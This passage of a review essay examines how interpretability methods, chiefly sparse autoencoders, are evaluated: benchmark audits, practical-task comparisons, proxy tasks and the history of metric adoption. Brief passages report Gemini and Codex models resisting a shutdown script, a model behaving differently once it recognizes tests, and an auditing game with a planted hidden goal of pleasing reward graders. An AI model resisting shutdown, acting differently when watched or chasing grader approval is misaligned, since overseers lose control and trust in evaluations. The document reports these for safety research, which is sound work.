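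The fully random SAE is the closest thing to a null model in these experiments. The trained SAE clearly beat it on all three metrics, but the random SAE's scores were still far from zero. Someone who saw only its probing score of 0.744 might well think it had learned something. Korznikov and colleagues therefore have good reason to recommend that researchers report frozen baselines alongside the scores of new SAE designs. These baselines show how much each trained part adds, but they don't settle whether the SAE has found anything real.

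### Chanin's audit of SAEBench

Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, published the audit in May 2026. It covered six metrics, including a version of sparse probing that others had later added to the package. That version uses 113 datasets instead of five and chooses the strength of the probe's regularization, a penalty on large weights, by cross-validation.

Chanin first checked whether each metric gives consistent scores by running it five times on one SAE with different random seeds. If s is the standard deviation of those scores, two SAEs tested once each must differ by about 3.93s for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

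| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing on five datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the difference has to be nearly as large as the score itself to be trusted. Under the threshold for ordinary probing, the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 in the frozen-baseline comparison would be too small to trust from single runs, so part of the apparent tie may come from a noisy metric. However, Chanin's thresholds come from a different SAE, and noise varied by up to a factor of two between the four SAEs in the audit.

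Next, Chanin saved copies of SAEs during training and scored each copy. A sound measure of quality should generally rise as an SAE learns, but both SCR and TPP fell with 500 latents removed. SCR also fell at its standard setting of 10 latents for two of the four SAEs in the main comparison, both of which use the BatchTopK design.

Most of the other metrics rose but distinguished poorly between similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. Only 7 of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that could be distinguished from random variation with any confidence: four measures of reconstruction, two versions of the 113-dataset probe and causal editing. On several of the others, including ordinary one-latent probing, each round of training produced a different winner, so the result of a single round was more or less luck.

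The last check used synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each and measured how closely their directions matched the true features. The table shows the rank correlation between this match and each metric. The rows marked "rare" use features too uncommon for the SAEs to have learned, so a sound metric should show little correlation in those rows.

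| Test | Fewest latents | Intermediate | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, common features (1, 4, 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing, rare features | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP, common features (10, 100, 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, common features (10, 100, 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Probing did reasonably well. Its weaker result with 16 latents is probably a ceiling effect, since almost every SAE scored above 0.99. TPP tracked the rare features better than the common ones. SCR looked acceptable with 10 latents, but with 500, better SAEs scored worse. Even with 10, it ranked a perfect SAE, built by hand from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

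Chanin therefore advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP, and calls the 113-dataset probe the most reliable of the metrics tested. The case against SCR and TPP is strong because they failed in both real and synthetic settings, and no plausible definition of quality ranks a perfect SAE below trained ones. Their failure also weakens one of SAEBench's main results, because they were two of the five metrics on which the Matryoshka design had led.

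The evidence for the 113-dataset probe is more limited. Chanin checked it for noise and on SAEs in training, but the synthetic test used a simpler probe of the same kind. The 113-dataset probe also uses only the encoder, so shuffling the decoder left its score at 0.881. It can therefore show that a latent is active at the right times, but not that the model uses the latent's direction. Causal editing detected the shuffled decoder and was as repeatable as the probe, but Chanin could not check it against known features because the synthetic data contain no facts to edit.

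## 2025–2026: judging methods by practical tasks

A metric that reliably ranks SAEs doesn't show whether SAEs are worth using. From early 2025, several groups therefore compared interpretability methods with simpler techniques on the same practical tasks. Prompting the model was often the hardest technique to beat.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests methods on two tasks. In concept detection, a method must detect whether a text contains a given concept. In steering, it must make a model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated request. The benchmark uses two of Google's Gemma 2 chat models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and tests two layers of each.

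The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically written labels for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. Every concept therefore already had an SAE latent attached to it. The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 texts written by a language model, half of which contained the concept.

Wu and colleagues measured detection as the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. They made some of the texts without the concept deliberately hard by using the same ambiguous word in another sense.

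For steering, a language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. In one example from a later study, a steered model had to name places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, but described Beijing. It got 2 for the concept "China" but 0 for following the instruction, so it scored 0. Another model, steered towards "alcohol", correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. Its ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gave a score of 1.5.

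The table shows averages over both models and all layers. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction for both jobs. LoRA fine-tunes the model through a small set of extra weights. The bag-of-words classifier only counts words, without using the model.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (maximum 2) |
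|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, published labels | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Prompting scored far higher than the other methods on the steering task, reaching about 1.07 on the larger model. The SAE's average score was less than a fifth of prompting's, and the SAE also scored lower than a plain difference in means on both tasks.

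Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor automatic labels might be partly to blame. The last row of the table helps to check this because its latents were chosen using the training texts instead of the published labels. With this change, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. Bad labels therefore explain most of the SAE's failure to detect concepts.

The bag-of-words classifier, which does not use the model, did about as well on the detection task as the better version of the SAE. A high detection score therefore does not show that a method has found anything inside the network.

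Methods also rank differently on detection and steering. In the table, the linear probe was almost the best at detection and the worst at steering. This matters less than a conflict between two faithfulness metrics, since a user normally knows whether they need detection or steering.

### The rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that AxBench had not done SAEs full justice. They replaced the automatic labels with a supervised procedure:

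1. Collect posts from a Stack Exchange forum, along with the tags that users gave them, such as "baseball".
2. For every latent and tag, measure how well the share of words that activate the latent predicts the tag.
3. Drop tags with too few posts (they settled on a minimum of 50) and latents that score poorly on an existing test of influence over the model's output.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

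They applied this to 11 forums and two layers of the larger Gemma 2 model, and scored the steering as AxBench does. On several forums, the SAE matched AxBench's LoRA score for this model, about 0.6, but remained below prompting. They also steered with 100 random latents, using their Neuronpedia labels. These did about as badly as in AxBench, so the gain probably came from selecting and labelling the latents.

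Steering got only modestly worse when Jørgensen and Hansen left out the test of influence in step 3. Latents chosen only because they were active on the right posts could also push the model towards the topic, although correlation alone does not guarantee this. Jørgensen and Hansen had tuned the procedure on seven of the forums and one layer. The second layer gave similar results, but they did not manage to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

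Some of the contrast with AxBench is less solid. Wu and colleagues chose AxBench's steering strength separately for each concept, but Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all features, while they tuned it for each pair. The comparison with LoRA is uneven too, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts. Prompting did better on the simple forum tags than on the Neuronpedia labels, and LoRA might have as well.

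The larger difference between the two studies is how they choose concepts. AxBench starts with a named concept, and the SAE has to supply a latent for it. Jørgensen and Hansen searched all the latents and all of a forum's tags and kept the 50 best matches, so their method offers nothing to a user who wants any other concept. Their result supports the claim that some latents have the effect their labels suggest, but it does not show that SAEs work as a general steering tool. The procedure also needs labelled posts, which could instead be used to compute a difference in means, and they did not report that comparison.

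The scoring also had errors. A model steered towards "Spain" wrote a comment in Spanish inside a piece of code, but the judge gave it 0 for the concept. A benchmark that measures practical success still depends on a metric, in this case scores from another language model.

### Google DeepMind's negative result

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose team had released Gemma Scope, reported testing SAEs on a safety task. The task was to detect harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar data because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training set.

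To test this, they trained classifiers on some jailbreaks and kept others for the final test. They also included harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as an instruction to repeat the text in capitals. The final test had 3,850 examples from different datasets.

An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations scored a near-perfect 0.999 on the scale AxBench uses for detection. A single SAE latent could not fit the training data. Classifiers with about 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar examples but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, contrary to the prediction. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

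The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. This lowered performance by only about 0.002 on familiar examples but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE was discarding information needed for the task.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of the latents that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected the data before the main comparison. The correction probably helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to rely on question marks, so the final scores understate what the SAE contributed.

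*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods, like SAEs, could identify false clues and poor data. A post about the work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that SAE results repeatedly looked promising until the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline.

Smith and colleagues changed course because of the experiment and other evidence, including AxBench, failed attempts to use SAEs for unlearning, and known defects such as feature absorption. The team made basic SAE research a lower priority and planned to compare related models and study models trained to deceive and models that reason at length. It kept SAEs as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour, but said that the field had probably invested too much in them.

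Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that the experiment tested whether relying on a few concepts helps a classifier, which is a claim about classification rather than SAEs. He said that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce classifiers that generalize better. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that if the justification for SAEs is practical, they should be useful for tasks people care about. He added that the size of the gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

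Marks also argued that such defeats should count against interpretability more broadly. A linear probe used only as a classifier explains nothing about the model, so if it performs better, the task needed less interpretability than researchers had thought, and a different interpretability method might have lost too.

### The case for proxy tasks

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., December 2025) turned this experience into a general proposal. It recommended that each project have a "North Star", a real goal such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested, and a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. It also recommended that researchers try the simplest methods first and develop complicated ones only when those fail.

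The team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would convince them that they had come closer to the goal. By this standard, SAE reconstruction error was a bad choice. They spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs that lowered the error, but could not say what a lower error would allow anyone to do.

Nanda and colleagues' main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Anthropic's alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become good at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers computed a direction for this awareness and subtracted it from the activations, after which the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The most effective direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better, although Nanda and colleagues say they would have expected SAEs to make this kind of steering easier.

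Several objections concern this standard's effect on research. If a project can continue only by beating simpler methods at a practical task, researchers may abandon a discovery about how a model works because it has no immediate use. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) responds to the proposal with the story of Galileo, who pointed a telescope at the sky when its practical use was to spot ships. Bau argues that interpretability can address old questions about what thinking and meaning are, whether or not the answers are useful.

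In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) defended full understanding on more practical grounds, arguing that someone who knows why a safety technique works is more likely to predict when it will stop working, particularly on future models unlike today's. Gao also argued that progress in this research can be measured. Researchers can replace activations with values predicted from an explanation, or apply causal scrubbing, and check whether the model still performs well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these tests, so there is plenty of room for improvement.

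As evidence, Gao cited circuits of about half a dozen neurons and attention channels that produce behaviours roughly as complex as name completion in GPT-2. But these circuits come from new models that Gao's team trained to have few connections, so they do not yet explain an existing model. A critic replied below Gao's post that full understanding is impossible because no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind. If the aim is only a better approximate answer to a particular question, the critic saw little difference between Gao's approach and the pragmatic one.

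Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research sometimes produces the largest breakthroughs and want part of the field to continue it, but they think it attracts more researchers than its value justifies. Their main reply is that a proxy task can test understanding. Researchers can derive a prediction from an explanation and check it, and they need to compare their method with simpler ones only if they claim it is better.

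One example involved no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. If so, a clearer instruction should stop the behaviour, and Gemini always complied once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority. Some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown under the same instruction, so the explanation may not apply to other models.

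This reply answers much of the objection and also fits Bau's story about Galileo. When a reader pointed out that Galileo had not acted out of idle curiosity, Bau agreed and added that Galileo's observations were relevant to Copernicus's theory. An observation that can count for or against a theory is close to what Nanda and colleagues ask for. Bau and Nanda's DeepMind team still disagree over how long a researcher should explore without one, since the team aims for signs of progress within two weeks.

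Another objection is that proxy tasks can fail in the same way as older metrics. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches a model writing "I should lie now" but misses strategic deception. They recommend checking regularly for such failures. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* agrees with the general approach but objects that Nanda and colleagues never explain how a researcher would notice that a task had stopped tracking the real goal.

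### Auditing games

An auditing game is a proxy task designed to test understanding. Its organizers train a model to have a hidden goal, and investigators try to find it. The organizers know the correct answer, as with the hand-built network in AttributionLab.

In 2025, Marks and other Anthropic researchers ran the best-known game. They trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with the systems that grade answers during training, including odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. Three of the four teams discovered this hidden goal. They had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth team could only send the model messages. The three successful teams used SAEs, but they also searched the training data and tested the model with unusual prompts.

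The result shows that outsiders can find a hidden goal, but it is weaker evidence for the value of SAEs. The unsuccessful team lacked both the weights and the data, so the comparison does not show which of them mattered. Nanda and colleagues add that a small fraction of the training documents were obviously suspicious, and that some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. They doubt that this would work on a real hidden goal. Marks also acknowledges that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, was a good baseline in the game, so although an SAE was enough to find the goal, it was not necessary.

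Simple methods have also done well at extracting secrets from models in other work. In a prefill attack, the investigator writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. Nanda and colleagues report that these attacks were the best available method for eliciting secret knowledge. They can reveal a secret without explaining how the model stores or uses it.

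To measure what an interpretability tool adds, organizers would need to give every team the same data, time and other tools, but give the tool being tested to only some teams. They would also need to include unaltered models, because if every model in a game has a planted goal, they cannot measure how often a tool leads investigators to report a goal that is not there. Organizers can also make simple methods harder to use. Nanda and colleagues suggest forbidding investigators from reading the model's outputs, which would simulate working with a future model whose outputs people could not judge for themselves.

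### Useful methods and true explanations

For someone building a filter for harmful requests, the DeepMind results favor the linear probe, at least for that model and similar data, because it was more accurate and needed less compute. Practical tests settle such questions more directly than any faithfulness score, because the task determines what counts as success.

The same results don't show whether the SAE described the model correctly. Smith and colleagues considered several possible reasons why it lost. One is that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, in which case even a perfect SAE would have lost. Another is that the SAE may have missed or distorted the relevant concepts. Either would explain the poor score, but only the second is evidence against the latents being real units of the model's computation.

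A successful intervention can be just as ambiguous. Subtracting the awareness direction from Sonnet 4.5 led to bad behaviour, but Nanda and colleagues point out that the direction might also have contained concepts related to misalignment. Subtracting it would then have caused some of the behaviour it seemed to uncover, though they do not think this happened. Researchers could check by subtracting the direction in situations that the model has no reason to take for a test. The model's behaviour should hardly change if the direction contains only awareness of being tested, but should get worse if it also contains concepts related to misalignment.

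## Why some metrics are adopted and others dropped

Researchers who introduce an explanation method don't have to use any of the metrics described so far, and many have used none. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes et al., 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced a method, published at twelve leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing. Of all the papers, 58% included a quantitative test and 22% included a user study. From 2016 onwards, the share with quantitative tests rose slightly, but the share with user studies stayed at about 20%. In NLP, *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) found that 32 of 50 works had no standardized evaluation or only an informal one.

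A later count found far less human testing. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database and confirmed human tests in 128 of them, or 0.7%. That figure is a minimum, because they examined only the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user interview", and counted all the others as having no human test. Their list of phrases did not include "user study". Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%, but Nauta and colleagues found three times that share at their selective conferences, so the true figure for the whole literature is hard to guess.

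Two reviews show which tests researchers favour. Nauta and colleagues list which of 361 papers used each test. *Unifying VXAI*, published in January 2026, counts works that proposed a metric or a new version of one. It sorts 362 publications, which contain over 400 metrics, into 41 groups. The groups in the two reviews match only roughly.

| Test | Papers using it, 2014–2020 | Works proposing a version |
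|---|---|---|
| Agreement with an expected explanation | 62 | 119 |
| Size of the explanation | 39 | 51 |
| Removing or adding features in ranked order | 31 | 75 |
| Randomizing the model's weights | 5 | 5 |
| Randomizing the training labels | 3 | 2 |

The 119 include tests on synthetic data, which Nauta and colleagues list separately (18 papers). Retraining tests such as ROAR count as removal in the first column, but *Unifying VXAI* puts them in their own group of 10 works.

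The low figures for randomization do not show that researchers ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues published their tests in 2018, only two years before the first column ends. The second column does not measure reuse, since a test that everybody adopted unchanged would count only once.

### Six possible reasons for adoption

The resources a metric requires partly explain whether researchers adopt it. User studies need participants, and ROAR requires training a new network for every setting. But few papers randomized a network's weights, which requires neither participants nor retraining. Deletion curves were popular even though they can take a lot of computation. Nauta and colleagues report that some researchers tested only a few points on the curve because removing features one at a time took too long to compute.

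Software libraries make metrics easy to use. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) describes Quantus, a library with over 30 metrics, as one of the most comprehensive. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts metrics under the same six headings as Quantus and picks three that measure faithfulness. One of them, faithfulness correlation, had the lowest consistency score of the ten metrics that Hedström, the lead author of Quantus, and colleagues tested in 2023. The library may have influenced this choice more than the evidence about reliability did, though the matching headings are only weak evidence of that.

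Quantus cannot explain the rise of deletion curves, however, because dozens of papers had used them before the library existed. Software support is also not always enough to get a metric adopted. Even the paper that introduced ScrubID reports no results for causal scrubbing, which its software supports. SAEBench may provide a cleaner test of whether convenience matters. Chanin, one of its authors, advised researchers in May 2026 to stop using two of its metrics, SCR and TPP. If papers keep reporting them, convenience will be a likely reason.

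A memorable negative result can also make a test well known. Nauta and colleagues cite the resemblance Adebayo and colleagues found between saliency maps and edge detector output as a clear example of why looking at maps is not enough, and in October 2026 Møller and colleagues still reported that their method passed the weight randomization test. Tomsett and colleagues had an equally striking result in 2019, when an edge detector ranked among the best methods on one version of AOPC, but researchers kept using removal tests. One difference is that Adebayo and colleagues' result counted against particular explanation methods, which a researcher can replace, while Tomsett and colleagues' result counted against a metric on which many published comparisons relied.

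Shared benchmarks have a mixed record. ERASER's two faithfulness scores became standard in NLP and were still in use in 2026. MIB fixed the settings for circuit scores in 2025, but circuit papers the following year often used their own settings. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* found that the field still used incompatible metrics. Researchers score SAEs by reconstruction and sparsity, circuits by how much behaviour they recover, and steering vectors by how much they change behaviour, although all three can steer a model.

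The effect of a prominent laboratory on adoption is harder to isolate. Google DeepMind's work on SAEs probably helped spread reconstruction scores, but the scores remained in use after its interpretability team turned away from basic SAE research in 2025. Redwood Research promoted causal scrubbing as a general standard, but few others adopted it, even before Redwood abandoned it.

The evidence best supports the view that researchers adopt metrics that agree with what they already believed. The most common test in both columns compares an explanation with the one people expected. *Statistics and explainability* (2024) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier, where researchers call an explanation correct if it marks the animal. *Unifying VXAI* warns that a map that always highlights the centre of the picture can do well on such tests. Convenience may also contribute, because many image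 datasets already include outlines of the objects. Wickstrøm and colleagues add that these tests usually have at most one setting to choose, compared with at least three for faithfulness metrics.

Prior beliefs do not fully explain which metrics are adopted. Deletion curves and weight randomization tests do not measure whether an explanation matches what people expect to see, and Guided Backprop failed the weight randomization test even though its crisp outlines look plausible.

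### Metrics and the methods that win under them

*Unifying VXAI* notes that metrics usually first appear in a paper that also introduces an explanation method. The researchers who propose a metric are therefore often comparing their own method with others. The table gives four cases in which a metric or benchmark shares authors with one of the methods it scored.

| Metric or benchmark | Method with a shared author | Result for that method |
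|---|---|---|
| AOPC (2015) | LRP | First on all three datasets |
| Deletion and insertion (2018) | RISE | First of four on both scores |
| MIB, variable track (2025) | DAS | Generally the best |
| AxBench (2025) | ReFT-r1 | Third at detection, and behind prompting and LoRA at steering |

In three of the four cases, the researchers who proposed the metric also proposed the method that won. This could happen even if nobody chose a metric for its result, because a new method that loses is less likely to be published, and researchers may base both their method and their metric on the same idea of explanation. For example, RISE and the deletion metric both rely on hiding parts of the image.

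Such a shared idea still weakens the evidence. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that ablation is central to both faithfulness metrics and some attribution methods, including Shapley-value methods such as SHAP. The paper describes cases in which removing a feature is bound to lower accuracy, so methods that rank the feature highly look faithful. It criticizes both the methods and the metrics for ignoring how the data arose. If both make this mistake, agreement between them cannot reveal it.

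Comparisons by other researchers are a better guide. In the 2021 survey of explanation methods, RISE again led on insertion, but LRP's success depended on the choice of removal test. Møller and colleagues instead trained a new method to score well on metrics that they credit to the RISE paper.

Researchers also criticize their own tools. Hedström co-wrote Wickstrøm and colleagues' paper on manipulating a metric's settings, and Chanin's audit undermined part of SAEBench. Critics can have a stake in the result too, as some of LRP's inventors did when they questioned the weight randomization test. Shared authorship is a good reason to look for an independent comparison, but it does not show why researchers chose a metric or whether the metric is valid.

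### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins studied a dispute in physics with a similar problem. Feiten summarizes his account in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, faint ripples in space, by measuring vibrations in a large aluminium bar. He reported about seven events a day, far more than most theories of the universe allowed, and six other experiments found nothing. To decide who was right, physicists needed to know which detectors worked. A working detector was one that gave the correct result, but they disagreed about what the correct result was. Collins called this the experimenters' regress.

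Collins (2018) argues in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* that negative results alone did not end the dispute. Some scientists also worked to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent. A member of one rival group told Collins that an ordinary paper reporting no detection "would have just sunk without trace", so the group published a forceful one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* defends the opposite view, that physicists rejected Weber's claim for good reasons. Weber's critics exchanged data and programs. They reanalysed their own data with Weber's preferred procedure and still found no waves. They also sent pulses of known energy into their detectors and detected them, which Weber's set-up failed to do. Weber also admitted to a programming error. Collins replies that calibration works only if people accept the artificial pulse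 as a fair substitute for a gravitational wave. One researcher did not, because an electric pulse at one end of a bar differs from a wave acting on the whole bar.

The regress applies to attempts to rank reasonable explanation methods on a trained network. A good metric puts the most faithful method first, but researchers need a good metric to find out which method that is. Cai and colleagues came close to this circular reasoning when they judged their retraining tests partly by whether Integrated Gradients ranked first.

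Calibration raises the same doubts here as it did in physics. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* added label-correlated words or sentences to texts, then checked whether explanations highlighted them. Plain gradients found most kinds of planted text reasonably well but ranked at the bottom on most of the paper's quality metrics. The explainer that searched for the best metric scores missed some kinds of planted text. Either the metrics are poor or planted text is a poor substitute for the features that models normally use, and this experiment alone does not show which.

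In other respects, interpretability researchers are much better placed than Weber's critics, who could not switch off gravitational waves to see whether a detector still registered them. Interpretability researchers can replace a network's weights with random numbers, or set every weight by hand so that they know which pixels matter. An explanation method that gives the same map for every network fails, whatever anyone believes about the correct map. The regress is therefore a weaker objection to rejecting a method than to ranking methods.

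Collins also describes "blind injections", fake signals that organizers secretly added to later gravitational wave detectors to see whether the scientists would find them. Auditing games use the same idea, but with a hidden goal instead of a fake signal. In Collins's view, even with the injections, scientists still had to agree on what the data meant. Researchers can similarly disagree about what an auditing game shows, because a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training.

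### Measuring temperature without a standard

The history of the thermometer offers a more hopeful comparison, described in NYU's course notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature*. Early thermometers contained different liquids, and their makers set them all to agree at the freezing and boiling points of water, but their readings differed between those points. When a mercury thermometer read 50 °C, one with alcohol read 44 and one with water read 26. To find out which was right, scientists had to know how each liquid expanded with temperature, but they needed a correct thermometer to test that.

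In 1772 Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water in known amounts and calculated what the temperature should be. At the halfway point, which was 40 on an 80-degree scale, the mercury thermometer read 38.6 and the water thermometer read 19.2, so De Luc preferred mercury. But the calculation assumed that water always needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree, and the chemist John Dalton disputed this.

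Henri Victor Regnault made progress in the 1840s by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, a property called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed this test because the type of glass affected the reading. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer read 360.5 °C in crystal and 354.0 °C in ordinary glass. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities never differed by more than about 0.3 °C. Regnault's air thermometers had small mercury thermometers inside to correct for the air in their thin tubes, which was acceptable because mercury's errors had little effect there.

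Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, according to the NYU notes. Scientists use a system they know to be imperfect to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first. Chang and Barwich (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, argue that the same process can improve tests of smell, so it is not limited to physics.

Researchers first evaluated probes by plain accuracy, then with control tasks, and then with increasingly precise ways of erasing a property. Each stage exposed a fault in the one before and kept part of it.

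Comparability is also a useful test for removal metrics, and many fail it. Their results depend on the value that replaces a deleted pixel, much as a mercury thermometer's readings depend on its glass, though neither should matter. ROAD's less visible replacements made rankings more consistent, which is the kind of improvement Regnault wanted. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) makes a similar comparison with clustering, the task of sorting data into groups without labels, where researchers also fall back on internal criteria because they have no correct answer to consult.

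But researchers cannot use comparability to choose between two types of instrument if each is consistent and they disagree with each other. This limit matters more for explanations than for heat. Regnault could expect a single answer because a body has only one temperature at a time. If Shanklin and colleagues are right, an explanation need not have a single degree of faithfulness, and no amount of iteration would make comprehensiveness and sufficiency agree.

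*Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* makes a similar distinction between temperature and quality of life, arguing that nobody can standardize what quality of life means. Faithfulness probably falls between the two. Researchers can agree to measure one precise quantity, such as how far the output falls when a feature is set to a stated value, and improve that measurement as Regnault did. They would still have to decide when that quantity is what they need.

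### How long criticized metrics survive

Criticism has rarely ended the use of a metric. Hooker and colleagues published the distribution shift objection to deletion curves in 2018, and Møller and colleagues were still using the curves as their main measure eight years later. Researchers were still using ROAR in November 2026, more than four years after Rong and colleagues criticized it. None of these criticisms was a complete refutation, and the critics often proposed repairs, but a paper that reports only the original score does not address their objections.

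Some researchers fix a metric when they see it fail. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) applied the deletion metric to a factory scene with two people and a robot arm. Removing the pixels that mattered for one person could leave the score for "person" high, because the other person was still visible. The paper therefore added a term for the position of the detected object and kept the rest of the metric.

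Other papers report criticisms of a metric but still use it. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) says that ROAR ranks methods inconsistently depending on the order of removal, and that popular metrics, including ROAD, vary a great deal between models and datasets. It then uses ROAR and ROAD scores from satellite and climate data to rank the faithfulness of common methods, citing some uniformity in the results.

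A similar case comes from mechanistic research, where Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that a successful patch can mislead. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) audited ten papers and found that they tended to report a metric, such as the size of a patch's effect, instead of testing the assumptions behind their causal claims. One person coded the ten deliberately selected papers, and a later extension to 30 relied on abstracts and metadata. The audit therefore shows that the practice continues, but it can't establish how common it is.

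Papers can cite a criticism without acting on it. Of the papers Suh and colleagues examined, 11 cited a well-known 2017 call by Miller and others for more testing with people. Only 6 of those 11 had done such a test, about the same proportion as among the other papers.

Precedent is probably one reason metrics last so long. Wickstrøm and colleagues observe that researchers often choose a metric's settings by following earlier studies, since they have no correct explanation to guide them. A researcher who drops an established metric loses the easiest way to compare a new method with published results. Each new paper that reports the old score makes it harder for later papers to omit it, whether or not anyone still thinks it is the best measure.

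## Whether current practice can prove a claim wrong

Criticized metrics survive partly because it is hard to tell what a bad result refutes. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it is false. The claim "this attention head copies names" is falsifiable because a researcher can disable the head and check whether the model still completes sentences with the right name.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, made an early demand for such claims. They argued that heatmaps and pictures of what single neurons respond to had persuaded researchers by intuition, and they showed how to turn a vague claim into a testable one. Their example concerns feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one kind of input:

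- "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function" is unfalsifiable, because it is unclear what it would mean for them not to be the foundation.
- "If selectivity matters, such neurons should exist" could be false, but their existence would show very little.
- "If selectivity is necessary, removing these neurons should lower accuracy" predicts the result of an experiment.
- The strongest version predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity. It also names a rival, that the network stores the feature across many neurons, and predicts what would happen in that case.

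A well-known neuron in a text model appeared to track sentiment, but Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2019 experiment in which removing it hardly affected the network's ability to detect sentiment.

### What a failed test refutes

In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that no experiment tests a hypothesis alone. Every prediction also relies on auxiliary assumptions, for example that the instruments work. If the predicted observation does not occur, then the hypothesis is false, at least one of the assumptions is false, or both.

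Ablating the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, for example, hardly lowers performance, because backup heads compensate. Someone who assumed that no other component could take over would wrongly conclude that the name movers do not copy names.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list assumptions that interpretability papers usually leave unstated.

| Method | Assumptions behind its causal claims |
|---|---|
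| Activation patching | The circuit includes every relevant pathway, patching does not switch on dormant ones, and the score measures the right behaviour |
| Sparse autoencoders | The latents match the model's own units, cannot be split further, stand for one concept each and together cover everything relevant |
| Causal abstraction | The match between algorithm and activations holds under intervention, and the search finds real matches |
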